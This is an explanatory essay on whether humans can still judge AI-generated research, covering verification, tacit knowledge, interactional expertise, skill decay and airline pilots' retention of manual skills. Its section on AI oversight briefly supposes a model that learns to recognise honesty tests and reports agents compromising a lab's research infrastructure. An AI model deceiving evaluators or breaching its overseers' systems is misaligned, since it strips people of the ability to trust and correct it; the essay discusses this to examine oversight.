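# How Much Science Humans Must Keep Doing to Judge Research Done by AI

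## What does judging research involve, and why is human ability to do it in doubt?

Judging a research result means deciding whether it is correct, what it means and how much it matters. Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor usually sends the manuscript to a few specialists, called peer reviewers, who look for mistakes and advise whether to publish it. Later, other scientists decide whether to build on the work, and doctors, engineers or officials decide whether to act on it. Hardly anyone learns to judge research separately from doing it. Doctoral students run experiments or prove theorems under a senior scientist, and over several years they learn to tell good work from bad by making mistakes and finding out why. Part of what they learn is tacit knowledge, know-how gained by practice that nobody can fully write down.

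Machines now do a growing share of the work through which people learned to judge research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Adam worked in one narrow area of one field, but today's AI agents, programs that plan and carry out work in many steps, can search the literature, write and run code, analyse data and draft the paper in almost any field where the work can be done on a computer. If agents do most of the research, how will people become competent to judge it, and how much research must they keep doing to stay competent?

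### Four tasks, followed through one paper

Judging a paper involves at least four different tasks. For example, an AI agent might use recordings that several laboratories had put online to write a very ordinary paper, which finds that neurons in some area of the mouse brain respond to visual stimuli. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* predicts that asking an agent to compute such an answer from open data will soon be easier than searching the literature for it.

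**Is it correct?** The reader has to check that the code does what the text describes and that the statistics support the claim in the abstract. Anyone who runs a thousand analyses on one dataset will find some effects by chance, and a paper that presents only the analysis that "worked" looks just like an honest one. This is called p-hacking, and AI agents can do it on a very large scale. So the reader also asks whether the analysis was chosen in advance, or whether part of the data was held back to confirm the finding. All of this is verification, which means checking that a result is correct by a method the field accepts, whether or not the reader understands why it holds. Mathematicians can hand much of this work to a proof checker, a program such as Lean that mechanically confirms every step of a proof written in its language, but neuroscientists have no equivalent.

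Judging research involves understanding why a result holds, which lets a reader explain it, challenge it and build on it. Suppose a study correctly reports that neurons in mice fire more when a screen lights up. The neurons may be responding to the light, or the mice may start running when the screen lights up and the neurons may be responding to the running. Someone who has spent months working with restless mice will probably think of the running straight away. "Activity" also has several definitions in neuroscience, as The Transmitter's essay notes, and the choice among them can change the answer.

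**Does it matter?** A correct, well-explained result can still be unimportant. A paper showing that a brain area does more than process smell adds little if twenty earlier papers found the same thing, but it could be a notable surprise if everyone had thought the area dealt only with smell. Readers can't judge this from the statistics, because importance depends on what the field believes and is arguing about. King still counts picking out questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" among the things humans do better than machines.

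**Is it safe to act on?** Suppose a company wants to use the paper to decide where to put electrodes in the brains of blind patients. The reader has to ask whether findings in mice carry over to people, what happens to a patient if this one doesn't, and whether a surgeon can undo it. Evidence that justifies another experiment may be far too weak to justify an operation. Weighing the chance of error against the harm it would do requires some knowledge of surgery and patients as well as neurons.

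Doing one of these tasks does not always require doing the others. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Doctors have safely prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked. People could therefore keep the ability to do one task while losing another, so whether humans can still judge AI research may have a different answer for each of the four tasks.

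### How much research AI does now

OpenAI has tried to measure this among its own researchers. In its 18 November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated that its agents had completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over those months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

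It also matters that somebody has already decided these tasks are worth doing and described them well enough to hand over. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes poor performance by the leading agents on open-ended research, but it predates the autumn's new models and may already be out of date. Still, OpenAI's staff were complaining about the agents' research judgment as late as November. In September, the company wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

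So doing research has moved to machines faster than judging it has. A field report by OpenAI and academic partners, on agents that modernise ageing research software, found the same shift on a smaller scale. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. The shift has gone further in pure mathematics, where AI settled conjectures in 2026 that had defeated human experts for decades. As a result, demand for people who can check research is rising while those people get less of the practice that taught them how to do it.

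The effect on volume is easiest to see at arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which gives figures on arXiv's behalf, reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling had taken eight years. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

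AI isn't the only cause of the growth, and a paper written with AI isn't necessarily bad. But arXiv's volunteer moderators, who screen papers for basic standards but don't referee them, can't keep up. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small group of authors who submit a great many poor papers. He said good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

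### Too much output and too little skill

arXiv's trouble is a shortage of judges' time. People often run this together with a different worry, that the judges themselves will get worse. *The Industrialization of Research* rightly keeps the two apart in its list of open questions about AI-driven science: who trains the next generation of scientists is one entry, and how to evaluate quality when quantity explodes is another.

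A journal editor can miss errors because she lacks time or because she lacks skill. A superb scientist with five hundred manuscripts to judge in a week will let bad papers through, but she'll catch the errors if she gets more time or more colleagues. An editor who has let AI run his analyses for ten years, and no longer notices when a control group is missing, will let bad papers through even if he has a month to judge a single manuscript. A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to give a reviewer as long as he wants with a flawed paper and see whether he finds the flaw.

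The remedies differ too, and can work against each other. A cap on submissions gives moderators some relief but doesn't teach anyone to judge research. If a journal has an AI system sort the manuscripts and write the first report on each, its reviewers get through more papers but may get less practice at finding errors unprompted. Sending reviewers back to the laboratory for part of the year might maintain their skills, but would leave fewer hours for reviewing. A loss of skill could also take longer to detect than an excess of submissions. arXiv could count its surplus within a month, while a field that stopped training people properly might not find out until its older members retired.

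One way people can come to lack a skill is deskilling, which means losing a skill they had because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system (not an AI one) for more than a decade. When the system was no longer available, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

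Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because a machine did the work through which people learn it. A programmer who starts a career with an AI assistant and never has to find a bug alone may never learn how. A refresher course can't restore that skill, because the programmer never had it. For research, this may be the more serious worry, because the tasks that are easiest to hand to an agent are often the ones students used to learn from.

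Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Suppose a reviewer correctly estimates with a rough calculation that an effect should be about 2%, but the AI's report on the paper gives 20%, and the reviewer accepts the AI's figure. The reviewer hasn't lost any skill, so more training in arithmetic wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

Finding out which of these has happened requires measuring unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without AI. Researchers in Poland compared how well experienced doctors found precancerous growths in the bowel before an AI system was introduced with how well they did on AI-free days afterwards, and the later results were worse. Unaided performance matters more for judging AI research than for many other jobs. It may matter less where the tool will still be available, which is why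 nobody tests accountants on long division. But a reviewer who can judge AI research only with AI's help has to trust one AI's opinion of another's work.

### Why AI oversight depends on this

Most bad papers do little harm, because people ignore them or drop the result after someone fails to reproduce it. Bad research on AI safety may do more harm, because companies quickly apply it to powerful systems.

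OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could also do safety research. Suppose it reports a new training method after which a model stops lying in tests. Someone must check that the drop in lying is real and ask why it happened, because the graph would look the same whether the model had become honest or had learned to recognise the tests. A person then decides whether to release the model to millions of users, but that approval is a formality if nobody involved can tell which explanation is right.

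Other AI systems will probably do much of the checking. The Transmitter's essay suggests that AI review may become more rigorous than human peer review, since agents have the time to go through all the data and code behind a paper. But systems with similar training may make similar mistakes, and *The Industrialization of Research* asks who catches the errors when the pipeline that produces results and the one that validates them have the same biases. Safety research also carries a risk of deception. King observes that experiments may be noisy, but the physical world isn't trying to fool anybody. Scientists who study an AI system can't assume the same of it, especially when another AI system ran the study.

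This is plausible. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. The company also concedes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Researchers are working on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check alone, but these methods usually still assume that a person can judge what the tools find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how well it oversees its agents' actions. This would be useful, but an agent can follow every rule and still write a wrong paper, and only someone who can judge the research will notice the error.

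### Breaking up "how much"

"How much research must humans keep doing?" has no single answer, partly because it contains three quantities.

How much science people must keep doing depends partly on the field. They may be able to give up much of it where a proof checker can confirm a result, or where errors can be found quickly and at little expense. They have more reason to continue where mistakes stay hidden for years, or where a company will act before anyone can repeat the work. The amount also depends on which of the four tasks is involved. Mathematicians could stop checking proofs line by line, for example, and still want people who know why the theorems are true.

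The number of experts also matters. A field might manage with a dozen whose verdicts everyone else accepts, but a group that small can share a blind spot or a funder, and some of its members will retire. Each question also needs more than one expert, so that they can disagree with one another on the merits.

Each person may need years of research practice to become a competent judge, but far less to remain one. This practice may not have to be original research at all. Repeating published experiments or looking for planted errors might provide some of it.

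The total amount of research humans must do is the number of people needed in each field times the practice each of them needs, added up across fields. But this total doesn't show how the hours are divided among people. A hundred people who each do twenty hours of research a year put in the same two thousand hours as one person who does it full time. The hundred can cover more ground and catch each other's mistakes, but if twenty hours a year is too little to maintain anyone's skill, none of them will be able to judge the field's research.

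## Can someone judge work they could not have done themselves?

If people can judge research that they couldn't have done themselves, they may not need to keep doing much of it. For some results they clearly can. Take the number 1,022,117 and look for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) will fail 168 times before getting to 1009, which works. Someone who already has the answer, 1009 × 1013, needs one multiplication: 1009 × 1000 is 1,009,000, 1009 × 13 is 13,117, and together they make 1,022,117. As the numbers get longer, the search becomes harder much faster than the multiplication does. (The multiplication confirms only the product, though. Whether 1009 and 1013 are themselves prime is a separate claim with its own check.)

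### A counterexample that anyone can check

AI helped produce a famous result of this kind in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, points very close together go to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points anywhere go to the same place, and a second polynomial map can undo the first.

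The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can undo it, because that output could have come from any of the three points. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0, and checking the other two lines takes another minute or so. Checking the determinant by hand takes longer, but it's routine algebra.

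In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" and explains why finding it was much harder. A determinant of this size could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They report that the counterexample's announcement credits the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it.

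Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* had argued in March that somebody very skilled needs to check answers at the research frontier, even in mathematics, but checking this answer didn't require anybody very skilled.

School algebra and some patience are enough to confirm that the Jacobian conjecture is false, but Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, still can't fully explain why. His explanation starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear expression, so three different pairs of linear and quadratic expressions have the same product. This is why the map in the counterexample sends three different points to the same image. But the construction works only for a particular slice through a larger space,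 and Tao admits he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong's *Jacobian Conjecture* accounts for which terms appear in the map but not for the numbers in front of them.

### Where checking means doing more research

Claims in laboratory science can rarely be checked so quickly. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) gives the example of solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid inside lithium batteries. If an AI agent proposes a new one, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only indirect evidence of whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months. If the sample then conducts well, somebody still has to work out whether the material is responsible or the shape of the sample distorted the measurement. Whoever checks the claim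 therefore does much of the work a discoverer would have done.

A choice of method is hard to check for a different reason. A paper shows the analysis its author ran, but to judge the choice, a reader has to think of the analyses the author could have run instead and know how each tends to go wrong. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that a researcher who can't program can't faithfully check a simulation, however plausible an AI makes it sound.

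Scientists can disagree for years about what a result means, even after everyone has seen the data. In 1982 Dan Shechtman recorded a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years before they accepted that the atoms in a solid can be ordered without repeating periodically. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011.

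### The case that judgment comes from practice

If a check takes months, people need a way to decide which results deserve one. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that scientists do this partly with tacit knowledge. Bisht and colleagues give the example of experienced laboratory researchers who notice that some data are suspiciously neat, or that a graph has the wrong shape, but can't fully explain how they could tell. People who make battery materials know which published recipes reliably produce unwanted by-products, and which families of compounds several groups have tried and abandoned. Hardly any of this is published, so a person or an AI that learned the field only from papers won't know it.

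*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) quotes a passage in which Polanyi and Harry Prosch imagine a layman who gets the use of an observatory to test a claim in astronomy. He wouldn't know how to work the instruments and might well break them. If he did manage an observation and it contradicted the accepted view, he could rightly assume that he'd made a mistake, as students do, so he could carry out the check and still learn nothing from it.

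The argument is good but easy to overstate. Some knowledge looks tacit only because nobody has published it. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and co-workers trained a machine-learning model on unpublished records of failed attempts to make certain compounds. The model then chose reaction conditions for new compounds better than experienced chemists did. Shechtman's critics also had plenty of practice, but their years of work with ordinary crystals probably made the pattern look more like an error.

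The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge added a problem that arises once a machine takes over the practice. Her 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But the operator learned to control the plant by doing it, and after a few years of watching, he has lost some of that skill and some of the working knowledge he needs to notice when something is wrong. He takes over only when conditions are abnormal, which is when he needs more skill than usual.

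Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand. They still have those skills, so the arrangement may work well until they retire. She pointed out too that if engineers give a decision to a computer because people aren't good enough at making it, it's unclear how a person could tell whether the computer has decided well.

A research reviewer can take weeks, ask for the data and consult colleagues, while a control room operator may have only seconds to react. But the extra time doesn't bring back working knowledge that the reviewer has lost.

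### Learning the talk without doing the work

The case of the sociologist Harry Collins helps show how much practice a judge needs, because he has never practised the science he studies. He began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over coffee and dinner. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he found he could follow their technical arguments and join in. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's talk and judgments that a person gains by spending time with its practitioners, without practising it.

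They give an example from 2000, when Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms was already quiet enough and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument, which the large detectors would need. It didn't, so he asked whether the new arrangement could add new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but considered this a tedious technical matter, not a fundamental obstacle. Collins had found a real gap in the argument without doing any physics, but he was borrowing from a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, and LIGO did go on to detect gravitational waves.

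Most scientific judging may be closer than it looks to judging work one could not have done. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, observes that peer reviewers have rarely practised exactly what they review, and that the committees he watched decided technical questions by talking rather than calculating. Even a gravitational-wave physicist learns only one or two of the field's specialities by doing them and learns the rest through conversation.

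Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge from a group questions two hidden people, one a member of the group and one pretending to be, and tries to tell them apart. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) found that people well versed in a group's language were indistinguishable in conversation from full members. In a later set of games, blind people passed as sighted more often than sighted people passed as blind (86% against 13%). Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, but few sighted people spend much time with the blind.

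Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter version of this test in *The Modified Imitation Game*, with less clear-cut results. They collected real and faked accounts of crossing a street and asked three groups to say which were which, scoring the judges on a scale where 0 means guessing. On accounts supposedly from blind people, blind judges scored 0.94, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around scored 0.68, and sighted people who seldom met anyone blind scored 0.44. The gap between the two sighted groups could have been chance, although the specialists had typically done the job for 13 years. Sighted judges also detected blind people posing as sighted more often than they would have by guessing, so the imitation wasn't perfect. The real accounts from blind people were nearly twice as long as the fakes, which may have helped judges tell them apart.

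Collins also took the test. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven questions to him and to a physicist in the field, and nine other physicists tried to work out which set of answers was his. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. The rules helped him, since they excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style.

By 2015 Collins had been seeing much less of the physicists and wanted to know what he had lost. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a larger test with eight new questions. Nine people answered, and several groups marked the answers without knowing whose they were. Each answer could earn up to four points, for a maximum of 32.

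| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

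The physicists' marks put Collins close to the specialists and well ahead of scientists from the same department. For judging research, it matters more how well each marker could tell the groups apart. When he marked the answers, Collins could separate the specialists from everyone else. The social scientists who didn't know his work gave all four groups much the same mark, so they couldn't tell wrong answers from right ones. Two physicists from another university, who worked on optics and particle physics, did little better on average, and one of them marked almost at random, so a general training in physics wasn't enough to judge the answers.

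The test covered only one man and eight questions, so the exact marks don't mean much, but his mistakes are informative. Collins marked down the physicists' answers about why a future detector should go underground, because he believed the main problem was wind changing the density of the air. That had been the accepted view when he was close to the field, but the physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, and he had missed the change.

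Collins and Evans therefore call interactional expertise "parasitical". Someone who has never played tennis can learn to talk about it expertly, but only because other people play. If nobody did, the talk would decay or drift away from the game. Similarly, a field could have many judges who have never done its research, but only if they stay in touch with people who do. All the practitioners in these tests were human, so the tests don't show whether people could stay fluent by talking to AI agents that do the work. Training a judge this way is also slow. Collins passed his first test after nearly a decade of immersion, longer than most doctorates take.

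### Relying on someone who knows

Most people who use a research result have neither kind of expertise, and they rely on somebody who does. Hardwig argues that this is often rational. A patient can have good reasons to believe that a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, without seeing those reasons or being able to follow them. But the patient's reasons concern the doctor and add nothing to the evidence about the disease. If the doctor relies on a specialist, and the specialist on a published trial, the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. The patient can raise an objection, possibly a decisive one, but only someone with the doctor's expertise can tell whether it succeeds.

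Scientists are in the same position for much of their own work. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has argued that AI breaks such chains, because there may be nobody at the end who understands how an opaque neural network got its answer. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that this opacity poses no new problem. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, if trustworthy researchers have properly tested how reliable it is in the relevant setting, even if nobody understands its inner workings.

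For AlphaFold2 this seems right. The organisers of a regular contest ask entrants to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the measurements. Hardwig's chain still ends with people who have evidence, because they measured the proteins or scored the contest. But this check works because there are many similar questions with known answers. There is no such set of answers for checking an agent's report on why a new battery material conducts well, or whether a new training method makes models honest. A good record on earlier questions is some evidence that the agent is right, but it may not carry over to a new kind of question.

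*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that a doctor who relies on an opaque but reliable system still doesn't know that its verdict is true, because from the doctor's position the verdict could easily have been false. By contrast, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that when an AI system has proved itself superior, users should replace their own reasons with its output, not just add the output to them. That could be sensible advice for a patient, but it would defeat the purpose of having a reviewer, who is there to provide a separate opinion.

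Heidari and Mohseni answer Ortmann directly, saying that depending on a human expert is acceptable because the understanding still exists in someone whom others can question, challenge and hold to account. If no human understands an AI's output, that understanding is missing from the whole community.

The part about questioning has become less convincing. Unlike most human authors, an AI agent will answer questions about its paper for as long as anyone likes, and Tao discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a chatbot while working out the explanation. But the answers still have to be judged, and Collins's test suggests that people outside a field can't tell a good answer from a merely fluent one, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

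Accountability is a more solid difference. A physicist who invents data can lose her career, which gives outsiders a reason to trust physicists even if they know no physics. Heidari and Mohseni note that people can hold an AI's developers to account but can't sanction the system as they would a colleague. Accountability may discourage careless work, but it doesn't help anyone find an honest mistake.

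Heidari and Mohseni also hold that understanding is an aim of science in its own right, so even answers that were always correct wouldn't be enough. Someone who only wants a better battery can reject that. It's harder to reject their practical argument that a system which has been accurate so far may fail in a new area, and that finding out requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on the same systems. Ortmann's position also depends on such a check, since it requires researchers who can test reliability properly. The two sides therefore disagree more about what competent humans must understand than about whether they are needed.

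### Which tasks need a practitioner

Of the judgments people make about research, whether a result is correct least often requires a practitioner. Anyone careful can check a factorisation or the Jacobian counterexample, and a tested instrument can be reason enough to trust a routine prediction. In the mouse study discussed earlier, someone who can program could check the code, but only people who have made such recordings and know how they go wrong could judge whether the recordings are sound.

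Understanding why a result holds depends more on practitioners. People like Collins can follow an explanation and find a weak point in it, but when Collins did this with Barish, he used an objection that had come from a working scientist. Someone still needs enough experience to suspect in the first place that the mice might be running.

A person can judge whether a result matters without having done the research, but only if they stay in contact with people who do it. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that linked gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves he believed he had detected years before. To an outsider, it looked like it might win a Nobel prize. When Collins asked around, he found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility in the field. The same paper passed arXiv's automatic screening in 2015. Physicists could ignore it because they knew its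 author, but they'll know less about the author when it is an AI agent that anyone can run.

Deciding whether a result is safe to act on can require practitioners from more than one field, such as a neuroscientist and a surgeon for the electrodes. Neither has to be able to do the other's job, but they need to understand each other well enough for the surgeon to notice when the neuroscientist's confidence comes only from an AI's report.

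## How fast do expert skills fade, and how much practice keeps them?

If research still needs practitioners, it matters how long they can go without practice before they lose their skills. Psychologists have measured skill loss for more than a century, but hardly ever in scientists. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory volunteers, soldiers, medical trainees and pilots.

### What happens to an unused skill

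In early experiments on skill loss, people generally performed worse after a break than when they had stopped, but they relearned the skill in less time than they had needed to learn it (Tatel, 2023, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*). Some of the first researchers experimented on themselves. In the 1900s, a psychologist named Swift spent 50 days learning to type, stopped for just over two years, and then practised for 11 more days to see how quickly the skill came back. Another tested his own typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80.

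In a 1998 meta-analysis, Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on how much skill people lose without practice. They measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally differ. According to Tatel's account, people had lost almost nothing (0.01) within a day of training, but 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would, after that long without practice, do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished it.

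The figure for a year is shaky because about half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2%, perhaps four results, came from gaps of more than a year.

Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more on mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than on physical ones (0.75). Accuracy also fell much more than speed (1.02 against 0.33). Reviewing research is mental work that requires accuracy, but these findings may not apply to it, because the mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with judging a clinical trial.

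Wang and colleagues (2013), who looked only at workplace-relevant training, also found that mental skills faded more than physical ones, though the losses they found were smaller overall. On most of their measures, complex tasks faded less than simple ones, possibly because people have to think harder to learn them. Judging research is both mental and complex, so the first finding suggests the skill would fade more, while the second suggests it would fade less.

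The two meta-analyses disagree about whether skill at continuous tasks, such as keeping aim on a moving target, fades faster than skill at fixed sequences, such as stripping a rifle. Arthur and colleagues found that it does, but suspected this was only because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also mental ones.

*Procedural skill retention and decay*, a 2025 meta-analysis, draws on far more evidence, with 1,344 measurements from 457 reports. People who didn't practise lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. However, the meta-analysis covers only skills that involve moving the hands or body, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. That would include some laboratory technique but almost nothing a reviewer does at a desk.

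Most of these studies also test people who have only recently learned a task. Tatel cites one in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first earning a certificate. A scientist with twenty years' experience would probably keep more of their skill. A 1992 meta-analysis found that people remember a task better if they keep practising after they can do it. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this, but 87% of the studies they analysed lacked the information needed to check.

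Relearning a skill is quicker than learning it the first time. This is the oldest finding and may be the most useful one for research. A biologist who has spent five years supervising AI agents might recover her skills in a few months at the bench, but a student who never had them would have to learn them from scratch.

### Pilots who can still steer

Airline pilots are a better comparison than typists because they are still working, supervising machines that do most of the flying. Bainbridge worried about this arrangement in 1983.

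Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the mental part of the job, such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same split in working pilots. Its 16 participants flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Each pilot flew a simulator at NASA while the experimenters varied the level of automation.

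In the hand-flying part, the pilots sometimes used the autopilot. At other times they steered by hand, guided by a flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer, while a computer managed the engines. They also flew without the flight director or the engine computer, using only the basic instruments. Only 2 of the 16 said they practised that way at least sometimes.

The pilots' lack of practice hardly showed in their flying. On the way in to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot, 11 with the flight director and 7 with neither, and these differences could have been due to chance. The difference was clearest when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle, but only 2 of 32 without them, so partial automation seems to have caused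 more problems than no automation.

Navigation went much worse. The experimenters took away the flight computer, which normally keeps track of the route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more when judging where to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude on the chart, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a mistake of this kind. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

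The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about failed instruments, and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Strayed from altitude or heading, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
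| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't investigate. The cockpit had other altimeters that worked, and all five pilots who failed to check them drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added power.

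Judging research is much more like finding these faults than like steering. If the skill fades in the same way, a reviewer who is out of practice might still notice that a number looks odd, but fail to work out why or what else it affects. A biologist might still be as good with a pipette as ever, and wrongly assume that their ability to judge research is just as fresh.

Pilots who said their airline's refresher training included puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the other pilots did. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines have pilots rehearse the same few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare them for a new one. Journals could make the same mistake if they trained reviewers on a standard set of planted errors.

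About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills, in which case attentive supervision would be a form of practice. Or attentive people may be better navigators to begin with. A sample of 16 pilots is too small to tell which explanation is right.

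The study's bigger weakness is that the team tested the pilots only once, so nobody knows how well they navigated before they began to rely on the flight computer. The results do match those of Mengelkoch's team, who knew how well their pilots flew before the break.

### Three landings in 90 days

Aviation regulators have to set legal minimums for recent practice before the evidence is perfect. To carry passengers, a US pilot in command must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot who flies by sight and carries no passengers can go almost two years without flying. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, as pilots do in cloud.

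Casner and colleagues think the 1971 study influenced the gap between the last two limits. Mengelkoch's team had advised regulators that pilots must practise mental skills more often than hand-eye skills, however well they learned them at first. That advice is a good reason for a stricter rule on instrument flying, but it doesn't justify six months in particular. The pilots in the study had already got significantly worse after four months, so if anything six months looks too long.

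There is even less evidence here for requiring three landings in 90 days. To test those numbers, researchers would have to compare pilots after gaps of, say, 60, 90 and 120 days, and vary how many landings each had made. Neither study did this. In the 2025 meta-analysis, accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month, or about a quarter of a standard deviation over three months. So 90 days isn't an absurd choice for a hand skill, but that calculation doesn't explain why the law requires three landings rather than two or six.

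Another problem with the rule is that it counts landings, which mainly exercise the hand-eye skills that last longest. Casner's pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none of them had spent any of that time keeping up their beacon navigation. A rule that scientists must publish one paper a year could fail in the same way, because they could meet it with papers whose methods an AI agent had chosen.

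### The accountants who didn't know what they had forgotten

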